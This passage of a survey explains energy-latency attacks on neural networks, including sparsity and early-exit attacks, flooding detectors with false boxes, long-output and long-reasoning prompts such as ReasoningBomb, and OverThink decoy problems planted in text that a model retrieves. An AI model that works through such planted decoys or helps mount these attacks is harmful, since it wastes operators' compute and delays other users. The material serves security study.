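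Preparing a picture for the attack takes far longer than the delay it adds. Krithivasan and colleagues estimate that the accelerator can process about 30 pictures with VGG16 in 600 milliseconds, but only 21 under attack. The attack therefore adds about 9 milliseconds per picture, while preparing one ImageNet picture took 20 minutes on a GPU. An attacker could prepare a few pictures and send them repeatedly, but could not alter a live video this way.

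### Spiking networks and reusable changes

Spiking neural networks depend on zeros even more. Their neurons send brief signals (spikes), and on suitable chips a neuron that doesn't fire requires almost no computation. Each spike triggers one synaptic operation per outgoing connection. Each operation uses 23.6 picojoules on Intel's Loihi chip, so an attacker who increases the number of spikes increases energy use roughly in proportion.

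SpikeAttack (2022) was an early attack of this kind and used ordinary images. In July 2026, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* extended the idea to event data, where a camera or artificial ear records only changes, stored as a grid of ones and zeros over time. Raptis and Stratigopoulos minimize an objective with three parts. The first counts the time steps in which each neuron stays silent, so a neuron that fires in 40 of 300 steps adds 260. The second is the reciprocal of the number of spikes for the original label, which falls from 0.1 to 0.05 when that number rises from 10 to 20. The third keeps the number of altered entries low. Because each entry must be 0 or 1, the program keeps a continuous score for it, rounds the score before running the network, and ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

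The attack altered only about 0.11 per cent of the entries in recordings of hand gestures, but it raised synaptic operations by a factor of 2.60. The network's answer stayed the same in 98.5 per cent of cases. The factor was 1.50 for handwritten digits and 1.61 for spoken digits, and the network kept its original answer even more often. The preparation is again too slow for live use, since altering one 1.45-second gesture recording took about four minutes on an NVIDIA A100.

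Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also built a universal attack, which flips the same fixed set of entries in every recording. They chose the entries by averaging the gradients of ten training examples per class, which took about a minute and had to be done only once. They left out the part of the attack that preserves the label, because its gradients differ between examples and would cancel out when averaged. The universal attack is much weaker than one tailored to each input, and easier to notice. For spoken digits, it raised the number of operations by 24 per cent, but the network kept its original answer in only 73 per cent of cases. For gestures, the figures were 9 per cent and 89 per cent.

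The paper presents the universal attack as the realistic threat, since a fixed light in the camera's view or a tampered sensor driver might deliver it. The attack was tested only in software, though, and a light can add events to a recording but can hardly erase them. The drain is also modest. The paper estimates about 70 joules of extra energy per day at one gesture per second. That is some 7 watt-hours per year, less than half the capacity of a typical phone battery. The estimate multiplies the number of operations by Loihi's published energy per operation and leaves out the power that the chip draws anyway, so the relative increase for a whole device would be smaller.

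### Making every early exit uncertain

DeepSloth makes a network run more layers, while the attacks described so far increase the energy or time that a layer needs. Hong and colleagues first checked whether ordinary attacks on accuracy already make networks run more layers by accident. They measured how well a network uses its early exits by its efficacy, which is roughly one minus the average share of the full computation that an input uses. Efficacy is near 1 if most inputs leave very early and 0 if none leave early. A version of VGG-16 with 14 exits had an efficacy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10, so an image needed about 23 per cent of the full computation on average.

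Most of the ordinary attacks made the networks faster. One that targeted the average error over all exits cut the accuracy of VGG-16 from 89 to 10 per cent but raised its efficacy to 0.85, and it raised MobileNet's efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93. Such attacks make the exits' predictions wrong but still confident, and a confident prediction stops the computation even when it is wrong.

DeepSloth changes the target. At each exit *i*, the network produces a list of probabilities *F<sub>i</sub>*, one per class. Hong and colleagues push all of these lists towards the uniform distribution *u*, which gives every class the same probability:

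$$\min_{\delta}\sum_{i}\mathrm{loss}\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,u\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.03$$

A uniform distribution over ten classes would give each a probability of 0.1, far below a threshold of 0.9. Targeting a random class would not work, since the exit would become confident again. Some networks stop when the highest probability is large enough, others when the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, is low enough. A uniform distribution has the lowest confidence and the highest entropy, so the same objective works against both rules.

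Hong and colleagues tried three versions of the attack, which differ only in the images their objective sums over. The standard version computes a separate change for each image. The universal version uses the whole training set to find one change for all images, and the class-universal version uses only the training images of one class. They tested the attack on VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet with added exits, and on MSDNet, a network designed with six exits.

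The standard version reduced efficacy by 90 to 100 per cent. If the efficacy of VGG-16 falls from 0.77 to zero, its average computation rises from 23 to 100 per cent, or by a factor of about 4.3. ResNet-56 starts at 0.52, so a fall to zero would only double its computation. The universal and class-universal versions reduced efficacy by 5 to 45 per cent. For a network that starts at 0.77, this would multiply average computation by 1.2 to 2.5 without any further work by the attacker.

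The delay can grow further if a small device runs the first layers and sends difficult inputs to a server for the rest, because an attacked image then also has to travel over the network. Hong and colleagues found that latency rose by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in a typical setup of this kind.

DeepSloth usually reduces accuracy, although its objective doesn't target accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the final output depends on the same early layers that the attack disrupts. Hong and colleagues also tried adding a term to the objective to preserve accuracy or reduce it further.

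SAME, a similar attack on language models with early exits, also targets models that stop once several exits in a row agree, however confident each one is. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, SAME keeps the DeepSloth objective and adds a term that pushes each exit towards a different label from the previous exit's. Any disagreement between consecutive exits resets the count of agreements.

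### Layers, tokens, precision and solver steps

The same approach works against most other ways of saving computation, and the attacks differ mainly in the stand-in they use. ILFO targets networks that skip layers. It pushes the network's internal values towards a state in which every block runs, and it penalises large changes to the picture. GradAuto also targets networks that skip channels, which are the individual filters within a layer. For each gate *G<sub>l</sub>* that opens above a threshold τ<sub>l</sub>, it adds the penalty

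$$\max(\tau_l-G_l,\;0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a gate at 0.3 adds 0.2 to the loss and a gate at 0.7 adds nothing, so the optimiser acts only on gates that are still closed. GradAuto also gives more weight to gates that control more computation.

SlowFormer attacks vision transformers that prune tokens. It places a visible patch in one corner of the picture rather than slightly altering the whole picture, and the same patch works on every picture. QuantAttack exploits dynamic quantisation, which stores most numbers in a short, efficient format and uses a longer one only for unusually large values, by creating more of these outliers. AntiNODE makes the solver in a neural ODE take smaller steps.

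| Attack | Target | Quantity the attacker raises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILFO | Networks that skip layers | Number of active layers | Layers run that the network would have skipped |
| GradAuto | Networks that skip layers or channels | Active layers and channels | Layers and channels run that the network would have skipped |
| SlowFormer | Vision transformers that prune tokens | Number of tokens kept | In a published example, most pruned tokens return |
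| QuantAttack | Vision transformers with dynamic quantisation | Number of outliers | More multiplications in the longer format |
| AntiNODE | Neural ODEs | Number of solver steps | More computation per input |
| SpikeAttack | Spiking networks, ordinary pictures | Number of spikes | About 1.7–2.5 times the spikes; same label in over 95% of cases |
| Per-sample attack (2026) | Spiking networks, event data | Number of spikes | 1.5–2.6 times the synaptic operations; same label in at least 98% |
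| Universal attack (2026) | Spiking networks, event data | Number of spikes | 1.09–1.24 times the synaptic operations; same label in 73–91% |

The formulas that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give for ILFO and GradAuto limit the visible change to the image but contain no term for the label, so nothing in these objectives prevents the altered image from causing a wrong prediction. Running more layers does not by itself make a network less accurate, since a network that skips nothing has at least as much computation to rely on. QuantAttack's formula includes a term for the label and another that keeps colour transitions smooth.

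Most of these attacks require fewer assumptions about the hardware than an attack on zeros, but all except AntiNODE still face a fixed ceiling.

### Flooding a detector with false boxes

Shapira and colleagues first tried to attack object detectors as sponge examples do, by making the activations denser. This failed because, according to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, detectors handle complicated scenes and their activations are often close to maximum density already. Shapira and colleagues then targeted NMS with Phantom Sponges, a single change to the picture that makes a detector report objects that don't exist.

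A false box slows NMS down only if it passes the confidence filter and is then kept when NMS compares it with the other boxes. Phantom Sponges has a loss term for each condition. The object term raises the confidence of as many candidates as possible, and the area term shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less. For example, two 10 by 10 boxes whose centres lie 2 units apart share 80 of the 120 square units they cover, an overlap of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes one of them. If both boxes shrink to 4 by 4 around the same centres, they share 8 of 24 square units, an overlap of 0.33, and NMS keeps both.

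The remaining loss term also uses overlap, but accounts of what it does differ. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say it reduces the overlap between pairs of candidates, in support of the area term. Shapira and colleagues, who designed the attack, use it to keep the real objects detected, by rewarding overlap with the boxes that the detector found in the unaltered picture. This fits the rest of their design, since a driver or a test program would soon notice a detector that reports thousands of phantom objects but misses the lorry in front.

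Overload, by Chen and colleagues, improves how the false boxes are spread out. In the example above, the attacker could leave both boxes at full size and move their centres from 2 to 5 units apart, which also reduces the overlap to 0.33. Overload moves the centres in this way and places new false objects in parts of the picture with few boxes, such as an empty stretch of road or sky, where many boxes can fit with little overlap.

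SlowLiDAR extends the attack to laser scanners, which record the surroundings as a cloud of points in space. Before the network receives these points, a program groups them in steps that have no gradient. The attackers replaced these steps with a smooth approximation in their own copy, computed the gradient through it, and then moved existing points or added new ones. White-box access must therefore cover the network, the preparation of its input, and the confidence threshold and overlap limit applied to its output.

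The limits on candidate boxes described earlier apply to all of these attacks. Once a detector sends its maximum number of boxes to NMS, the attacker can only limit how many of them eliminate each other.

### Delaying the end of a text

For a text generator, the natural proxy for energy use and latency is the probability of the EOS token. In the simplest case, the model chooses EOS with the same probability *p* at every step, and the average output has 1/*p* tokens. An attacker who lowers *p* from 0.04 to 0.002 therefore raises the average output length from 25 tokens to 500.

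Real models don't keep *p* constant, and many always choose the most probable token. In that case the attacker needs to push EOS just below its strongest competitor. Suppose a translation is complete after 25 tokens, and the model gives EOS a probability of 0.6 and a comma 0.3. If the attacker can get EOS down to 0.25 and the comma stays at 0.3, the sentence continues, and the attacker faces the same problem again at the next token. Since the output may end at any step, a basic objective averages over all *T* steps of the current output:

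$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{t}(\mathrm{EOS}\mid x+\delta)$$

The gradient is reliable only for the text the model has just generated. Changing the input may change the words the model generates, and the probabilities at later steps depend on those words. The attacker therefore has to regenerate the text and recompute the gradient after each change, which makes the search slow for long outputs.

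Another difficulty is that text cannot change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can, because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "car". Shumailov and colleagues therefore used gradients only for images. Their large increases for language models came from a genetic search, even when they had full access to the model. With that access, the search used the model's weights to estimate the number of operations.

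Gradients can still help with text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to these numbers indicates which replacements are likely to lower the probability of EOS. The attacker then runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best. NMTSloth attacks translation systems by making small changes to the input sentence, and Engorgio searches for prompts that keep large language models generating text. Verbose Images targets vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, and alters the picture instead of the text because pictures can be changed in small steps. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also list NICGSlowDown, which attacks image captioning, and SlothSpeech, which attacks speech recognition. All these attacks aim to increase the number of decoder steps.

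These attacks can hardly avoid changing the prediction, because a translation that should have 25 tokens but runs to 500 is a different translation. Gu and colleagues note that the output may be repetitive, cut off at the length limit or useless for the task. The user will often notice, but only after the model has done the work and, on a server, after other customers have had to wait.

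## Black-box attacks on classifiers, detectors and translation systems

The attacks described so far need a copy of the model, because the attacker computes gradients on it. Customers of a commercial service usually have no copy, so a black-box attacker has to work from what the service returns. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the tokenizer but not the weights. Shumailov and colleagues note that anyone who knows a model's dictionary of tokens can design the worst input without a search.

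They also distinguish two kinds of black-box attacker. An interactive attacker can send as many inputs as they like and measure the time or energy each one takes. A blind attacker can't measure anything, so they send inputs prepared elsewhere and hope they work. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues put both in the same class, although most of the methods below require these measurements.

### What an outsider can observe

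Anyone who can query a service can measure its response time, but the measurement includes network delay and any time spent queued behind other customers' requests. Some services also report their own processing time. Energy use is harder to measure. Processors and GPUs have built-in energy counters, but reading them normally requires running software on the machine, so this method suits an attacker who owns a device such as a phone or camera but cannot inspect the model inside it. Output length also indicates how much computation was done, since a longer translation takes more decoder steps. Services that charge by the token often report the token count with each response, which gives the number of decoder steps without network noise.

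Measurements of time and energy can be very noisy. Shumailov and colleagues found that time depends on the current state of the hardware, while energy is steadier. When they ran black-box experiments on two servers with similar configurations, the readings sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10.

### Searching by measurement

The black-box attack in *Sponge Examples* uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a pool of random inputs, for example 500 strings of 50 characters. It sends each string to the target and records the response time or energy use as the string's fitness. The 10 per cent with the highest fitness, here 50 strings, become parents. To make a new string, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, sometimes swaps the two parts, and changes a few words at random. It refills the pool in this way and measures again. If the tokenizer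 splits some sequence of characters into many tokens, strings that contain it take longer and are more likely to become parents, so the attacker can find slow strings without knowing why they are slow.

For images, the program mixes two parents pixel by pixel. Shumailov and colleagues limited random changes to 1 per cent of the pixels at a time, because random noise leaves relatively few non-zero activations in a classifier and too much of it undid the progress. They also kept pictures from at least 20 classes in the pool, since activation density varies from class to class.

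Shumailov and colleagues tested the search on an English-to-French translator in their own laboratory, using a pool of 1,000 inputs of 15 characters each. One version selected strings by GPU energy, another by GPU time, and a white-box version by an estimate of the number of operations. Their conference slides report that all three worked equally well, so for this kind of search, measuring time was about as useful as having access to the model's weights. Strings selected by GPU time also raised energy use on the simulated chip. In most of their experiments, the search improved little after about 100 rounds.

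### Timing Microsoft's translator

The test on Azure used the same method, with response time as the fitness measure. Shumailov and colleagues ran the search four times in a row, with a pool of 500 strings over 50 rounds each time, or up to 25,000 measurements per run. They sent one string at a time, at night in the data centre's time zone, and used only 50 characters per request, although Azure accepted 10,000. All four runs found strings that took far longer than ordinary text, up to about 6 seconds compared with an average of 1 millisecond.

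The meaning of that 1-millisecond baseline is not entirely clear. Shumailov and colleagues give it for both the response time measured at their own server, which includes the network, and the time that Azure reported. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 1-millisecond round trip would require a data centre less than 100 kilometres away, and they say only that it was on the same continent. The baseline is therefore more likely to be Azure's own processing time. For a customer with a network delay of 50 milliseconds, for example, the response time would rise from 51 to 6,050 milliseconds, a factor of about 119.

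A time of 1 millisecond is very short, even as processing time. One of the translators in the researchers' laboratory needed 56 milliseconds on a GPU for an ordinary input. Azure may have had a much faster system, or it may have returned stored translations of common text. If it returned stored translations, the factor of 6,000 would be the ratio of the time for a new translation to the time for a lookup.

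Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure was caching translations, because response times for the strings in the pool fluctuated in a way they had never seen on their own machines. A cache returns a stored translation almost immediately, so when the program resends a slow string that has stayed in the pool, it records a short time and discards one of its best strings. The search succeeded anyway because it kept producing new strings. They could not measure Azure's energy use, but inferred from their laboratory results that it had probably risen by a factor of thousands as well.

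### Estimating a gradient from queries

Some attackers estimate a gradient by measurement. In a common version of this technique, called zero-order optimisation, the attacker picks a random direction *u*, shifts the picture *x* slightly along it and slightly against it, and compares the costs *C*:

$$g\approx\frac{C(x+\sigma u)-C(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u$$

The small number σ sets the size of the shift. If the model uses 104 units on one picture and 100 on the other, the attacker moves a little towards the first and repeats the test with a new *u*. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, estimating a single gradient by testing each colour value separately would take 301,056 queries. Testing a random direction takes two queries but gives only a rough estimate, so the attacker needs many steps.

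Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, apply zero-order optimisation to vision-language models that customers can reach only through an interface. They combine it with a detailed model of what increases the computation needed for inference, because the number of output tokens is a poor guide on its own. If two slightly shifted pictures both produce a 30-token answer, the difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The altered pictures look unchanged to a person and increase computation by up to 128.47 per cent, a factor of about 2.28, though the increase for typical pictures may be smaller.

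### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker can also prepare inputs on a surrogate, a model they own, and send only the finished inputs to the target. This works if the two models have the same weakness. In their main table, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues mark six of the 16 purely white-box attacks, including Phantom Sponges and the sparsity attack of Krithivasan and colleagues, as transferable to other architectures.

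The sparsity attack has a second stage that helps to keep the original label. As Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe it, the program first optimises the picture for non-zero activations and the label together, then uses a binary search to find the best weight λ for the label term. If the picture keeps its label at λ = 1 and loses it at λ = 0, the program tries 0.5, and then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result. When the attack uses a surrogate, the search preserves the surrogate's label, but the target may still give a different one. An attacker who can see the target's labels can check this with a single query.

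Transfer between translators was much weaker than a direct attack. Shumailov and colleagues prepared strings on one English-to-German translator, where they multiplied time and energy by 26 to 43, depending on the hardware. On three other translators, the same strings reached only 1.6 to 3.3. Random text does nearly as well, as a comparison with their other experiments suggests:

| Target | GPU energy, transferred strings | GPU energy, random strings |
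|---|---|---|
| English to French | 2.81 times | 2.72 times |
| English to German (another model) | 1.75 times | 1.36 times |
| English to Russian | 2.68 times | 2.76 times |

The two columns come from separate experiments with different baselines, so the small differences between them mean little. The results do suggest that the attack transfers mostly because tokenizers in general split unfamiliar text into many tokens. The much larger increase on the original translator probably depends on details of that model. Elsewhere, on a test of what pronouns refer to, random strings of 50 characters multiplied RoBERTa's GPU energy use by 13.5, about half the factor for optimised strings.

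Attacks on image classifiers had little effect to transfer. When Shumailov and colleagues tested pictures made for one network on another, the share of non-zero values was at most about two percentage points higher than for ordinary photographs. On MobileNet-V2, pictures made for other networks gave a slightly lower share than ordinary photographs did.

With an object detector, a black-box attacker sees only the boxes that pass the confidence filter and survive NMS. If an alteration raises a false box's confidence from 0.05 to 0.20 and the threshold is 0.25, the output doesn't change, so the attacker can't tell that the alteration helped. *Overload* (2023) says that nobody had yet studied black-box latency attacks on detectors. It suggests that its method of placing false objects in empty areas might help, since the method needs no gradient.

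A year later, *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented such an attack. It produced false objects, which the paper calls ghost objects, in several common detectors and in Google's Vision API, without prior knowledge of the target. The average cost was less than one dollar per attack. The extra processing time is harder to judge from outside than the number of false objects. A service may return extra objects after only a small increase in NMS time, or do far more work but return a shortened list. An attack developed on one detector can also fail on another.

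### Learning to predict the energy

An attacker can also build a model of the target's energy use, rather than a surrogate that imitates its task. The attacker runs a varied set of inputs on the target, records the energy used for each, and trains a small network to predict that energy from the input. Because the attacker has full access to this network, they can follow its gradient to inputs with high predicted energy use. They then need to measure the best candidates on the target, because the search also finds inputs whose energy use the network overestimates.

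This approach suits networks that skip layers, because their energy use jumps each time another layer switches on. A predictor trained on many images can smooth out these jumps and indicate which changes to an image bring the next layer closer to switching on.

EREBA, from 2022, is the main example. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list it as a black-box attack that aims to maximize the estimated energy use of networks that adapt their computation to the input. Its designers tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain small images. Larger images would probably require more energy readings to train a reliable predictor of energy use. The attacker needs access to these readings, so a remote customer could use the method only with a substitute such as response time.

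### Nearly uniform pictures

An attacker who knows what kind of picture makes classifiers in general do more computation may need no search. Pictures with large flat surfaces are one such kind, because their weak filter outputs tend to stay nonzero after ReLU. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, by Müller and Quiring, describes two attacks based on this. The first runs the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set through a classifier and keeps the 100 with the highest activation density. The second generates almost uniform pictures, whose colour values typically differ from a common mean by only about two of 255 brightness steps. Without this variation, every picture would be identical, and an operator could easily detect the repetition.

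The table gives the average share of non-zero values after ReLU.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Genetic search | Gradient attack | Densest photographs | Nearly uniform pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
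| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

Nearly uniform pictures raised the density by 10 to 20 per cent and beat both older attacks on three of the seven networks. They took almost no time to make, whereas the genetic search and the gradient attack took 23 to 136 minutes per picture. Choosing natural photographs took at most 8 seconds per photograph kept.

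Müller and Quiring measured density, not energy. When Shumailov and colleagues raised the density of ResNet-18 by 0.089 with their gradient attack, energy use on their simulated chip rose by only 3.1 per cent. If the relation is roughly linear, the increase of 0.118 from uniform pictures would raise energy use by about 4 per cent. Müller and Quiring also explain why a picture can't raise density much further. The filters in a layer respond to different patterns, so no picture strongly activates them all, and the picture's influence fades in the deeper layers.

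The effect carries over between classifiers because many of them use the same sequence of batch normalisation and ReLU. Müller and Quiring ranked the photographs by density on each network and compared the rankings. The average Kendall correlation was 0.636, which means that, ignoring ties, a photograph that is denser than another on one network is also denser on a second network about 82 per cent of the time. A blind attacker can therefore use any public classifier to choose photographs.

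One earlier finding fits this explanation poorly. For ResNet-18, Shumailov and colleagues found the highest densities in pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys and the lowest in pictures of wings and spotlights. Yet a picture of a wing against the sky presumably has more flat surfaces than one of a greenhouse full of plants. The results may disagree because Shumailov and colleagues averaged density over the whole network, while Müller and Quiring counted only values after ReLU.

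### What each method demands of the attacker

Shumailov and colleagues don't give the price of their queries to Azure. Assuming $10 per million characters, a run of 25,000 strings of 50 characters would cost $12.50, and all 200,000 queries in the project would have cost about $100. If each answer took one second on average, a run would last about seven hours.

| Method | Queries to the target | Time and money | What the attacker must know or see |
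|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Up to 25,000 per run on Azure | Hours; about $12.50 per run at the assumed price | Response time or energy for each query |
| Zero-order search | At least two per step in the common version | Rises with the number of steps | An output or reading that varies with the cost |
| Transfer from a surrogate | None during preparation | 23 to 136 minutes per picture with the older attacks; no fees | A model with the same weakness |
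| Learned predictor | Enough to train it, plus a few checks | Measurement first, then training | Energy readings or a substitute |
| Nearly uniform pictures | None, or a few to tune the brightness | Seconds at most | That the target uses ReLU and its chip skips zeros |

Researchers use the term "black-box" loosely, as the last row shows. Müller and Quiring assume no access to the architecture, but their attack works only if the attacker correctly guesses the general type of network and chip. An attacker who has confirmed that guess has partial knowledge, which is grey-box access. It is also unclear whether transfer attacks are black-box, since a good surrogate has to resemble the target.

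Shumailov and colleagues also assumed no limit on the number of requests. A limit would slow a genetic search but not necessarily stop it. At 100 requests per minute, 25,000 queries take a little over four hours. After the search, an attacker with a string that occupies a translator for 6 seconds could occupy it for an hour by sending the string 600 times, which would cost 30 cents at the assumed price. A cache would answer exact repeats almost at once, so the attacker would need many different strings. The search produces a pool of 500, although their response times on Azure varied greatly.

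## Black-box attacks on served language and reasoning models

Most people use large language models through a website or a programming interface and see only the text that comes back. This access is enough for an attack, because anyone who can influence how much text the model generates can influence how much energy and time it uses. On a chat service, an attacker can prompt the model for longer output in ordinary sentences, without the timing measurements or estimated gradients that other black-box attacks rely on.

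Reasoning models give the attacker more to work with, because every token of their reasoning adds to the cost as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

$$C\approx\kappa\,(L_{\text{in}}+L_{\text{reason}}+L_{\text{out}})$$

where the three lengths count the tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost per token. A 60-token question that leads to 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer costs 5,260κ, and the reasoning accounts for 95 per cent of it. The formula is rough. A GPU can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates output one token at a time, so an output token costs more than a prompt token.

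Whether the attacker or the operator pays for a long response depends on the pricing. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, a response of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents. An attacker who pays by the token covers that cost, but the operator covers it on a flat monthly subscription. Liu and colleagues assume a subscription that limits the number of messages but not the computation behind each one, and that the attacker may hold several accounts to get around the limit.

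### Longer answers

The simplest method is to ask for a lot of text, which AutoDoS (2025) automates. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how AutoDoS expands a request through tree-structured queries. The attacker's program refines the prompt using the target's responses. Branching makes the answer grow quickly. If a request covers 6 topics with 5 sub-questions each, and each sub-question takes 250 tokens to answer, a complete answer takes 7,500 tokens.

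When Liu and colleagues ran AutoDoS against ten models, the responses averaged 11,585 tokens, compared with 1,158 for short factual questions. The reasoning averaged 1,187 tokens, so most of the extra length was in the visible answer. The prompts were also long, averaging 5,215 tokens.

An attacker may not need an automated search. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, used plain-language templates to request long texts. Across 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the output was on average 11.8 times as long as the prompt. They estimate that optimising a prompt takes 100 to 500 times as much money and time as preparing such requests.

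Optimised prompts can also fail on models other than the one the attacker optimised them on. When Liu and colleagues sent prompts from Engorgio, a white-box attack, to their ten models, the average response had between 282 and 731 tokens, fewer than for the factual questions. Such prompts look like gibberish, and their effect probably depends on the original model's weights.

### Longer reasoning

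Liu and colleagues created ReasoningBomb by training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. This training needs a score for every puzzle, and the obvious one, the length of the target's response, takes longer to measure as the attack improves. In their test, seven increasingly effective puzzles took 23 to 191 seconds each to measure on eight A100 GPUs.

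They therefore trained a small network to predict the length instead. It uses the internal values that an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights computes from the puzzle before it generates anything. The score for a puzzle *p* is

$$R(p)=r_{\text{len}}(p)+w\,r_{\text{div}}(p)$$

The first term rises with the predicted length. The second, weighted by *w*, is one minus the puzzle's average similarity to the others in its group of eight. A puzzle that exceeds the token budget scores zero. Without the second term, the trained model wrote almost the same puzzle every time, so an operator could have stored and reused part of the computation.

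The prediction is crude, identifying the puzzle with the longer response in about 71 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was equally accurate for a different model, Qwen3-32B, so the attacker can prepare puzzles without querying the target. Liu and colleagues report 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. This almost certainly excludes the pass through the 32-billion-weight model, since reading 64 gigabytes of weights from the memory of eight A100s takes about 4 milliseconds. Even with that pass included, prediction is far faster than generating the response.

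They tested the puzzles on ten models, all released by the end of 2025: two without a reasoning phase, five open reasoning models and three commercial ones. The table gives the average number of tokens per response for five of the ten, with ReasoningBomb limited to puzzles of 256 tokens.

| Model | Short factual questions | Competition maths | AutoDoS | Untrained model's puzzles | ReasoningBomb |
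|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 8,460 | 6,400 | 6,783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 32,285 | 20,465 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 18,684 | 15,949 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 4,199 | 15,721 | 21,538 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning phase) | 195 | 3,738 | 2,682 | 2,958 | 4,148 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 11,585 | 13,904 | 18,759 |

Liu and colleagues report that the puzzles produce 6 to 7 times as many tokens as harmless queries. This figure matches a baseline of about 2,713 tokens, halfway between the average for the factual questions and the average of 4,267 for a set of trick questions. The puzzles' 18,759 tokens are about 6.9 times that baseline. They are 16.2 times the average for the factual questions alone, but only 1.57 times the average for competition maths. An operator whose customers often ask hard maths questions would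 therefore find these puzzles much less unusual.

Training also contributed less than these factors suggest. Before training, and with its reasoning mode off, the same small model already wrote puzzles that led to an average of 13,904 tokens, and training raised this by 35 per cent. On GPT-5, the gain from training was only 6 per cent with the 256-token budget, but 52 per cent with a 128-token budget.

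The largest ratio in the abstract, 286.7, is the response length divided by the attacker's prompt length. Puzzles written under the 128-token budget averaged 60 tokens and led to responses of 17,096 tokens. Unlike an amplification factor, this ratio does not compare the attack with harmless use. A harmless 15-token question with a 1,158-token response would score 77. The ratio can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Puzzles written under the 256-token budget led to longer responses, which cost the operator more, but scored only 103.7 because they averaged 181 tokens.

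Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, lengthen the reasoning by breaking the logic of maths problems. A program splits each problem into its premises and its question. A genetic search then swaps questions or single premises between problems, deletes premises, or adds irrelevant ones. The resulting problem may have no answer, and reasoning models tend to go over such problems again and again. The search keeps ten problems per generation and runs for five generations, which takes about 60 queries. It ranks the problems by

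$$f(x)=\alpha\,\hat L(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat M(x)$$

Here *L̂* measures the length of the reasoning and *M̂* the number of expressions in it that signal hesitation or self-correction. Each is the number of standard deviations from the generation's average, so a 3,000-token response scores 2 if the average is 2,000 and the standard deviation 500. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, responses averaged 18,315 tokens with α = 0.7 and 6,258 with length alone (α = 1). With ten problems per generation, some of this difference may be chance. In another test, which transferred problems from a small model to DeepSeek-R1, α = 0.5 produced fewer tokens on MATH than length alone did (2,441 against 7,018).

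The main results for MATH, in average tokens per response, were as follows.

| Model | Original problems | Premise removed by hand | Genetic search | Search ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 | 3.6 |
| GPT-o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 | 4.2 |

The headline factor of 26.1 comes from DeepSeek-R1's longest response, which rose from 467 to 12,206 tokens. A factor of about 4 seems more typical, based on the other three models. DeepSeek-R1's baseline also looks suspiciously low, since Liu and colleagues counted 791 tokens for the same model on short factual questions and 18,136 on competition maths. Wang, Cao and colleagues also give two different baselines for DeepSeek-R1 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, with 202 tokens in one place and 685 in another.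 The higher baseline would reduce the factor on SVAMP from 17.8 to 5.2.

Removing a premise by hand already lengthens the responses considerably, and the search multiplied their length by a further 1.4 to 2.0 on MATH. The attacker can also run the search on a cheaper model. Problems evolved on the small open model Qwen3-14B made the four targets' average responses 2.3 to 8.1 times as long on SVAMP.

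### Costly text in material the model reads

A language model often processes text that its user did not write. A search assistant adds web pages to the prompt, and a company's help desk adds documents from its files. An agent, a model that can operate other programs, receives descriptions of its tools. An attacker who can write to one of these sources can make another user's request use more energy or take longer without querying the service, and is therefore blind in Shumailov and colleagues' sense.

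In OverThink, an attack from 2025, the attacker inserts a decoy problem into text that the model may retrieve. The problem requires a lot of reasoning, and a model that retrieves the text while answering an ordinary question works on the decoy as well. The extra tokens are in the hidden reasoning, so the user may notice only that the answer is slow. If the company behind a search assistant pays a model provider by the token, it also pays for the decoy.

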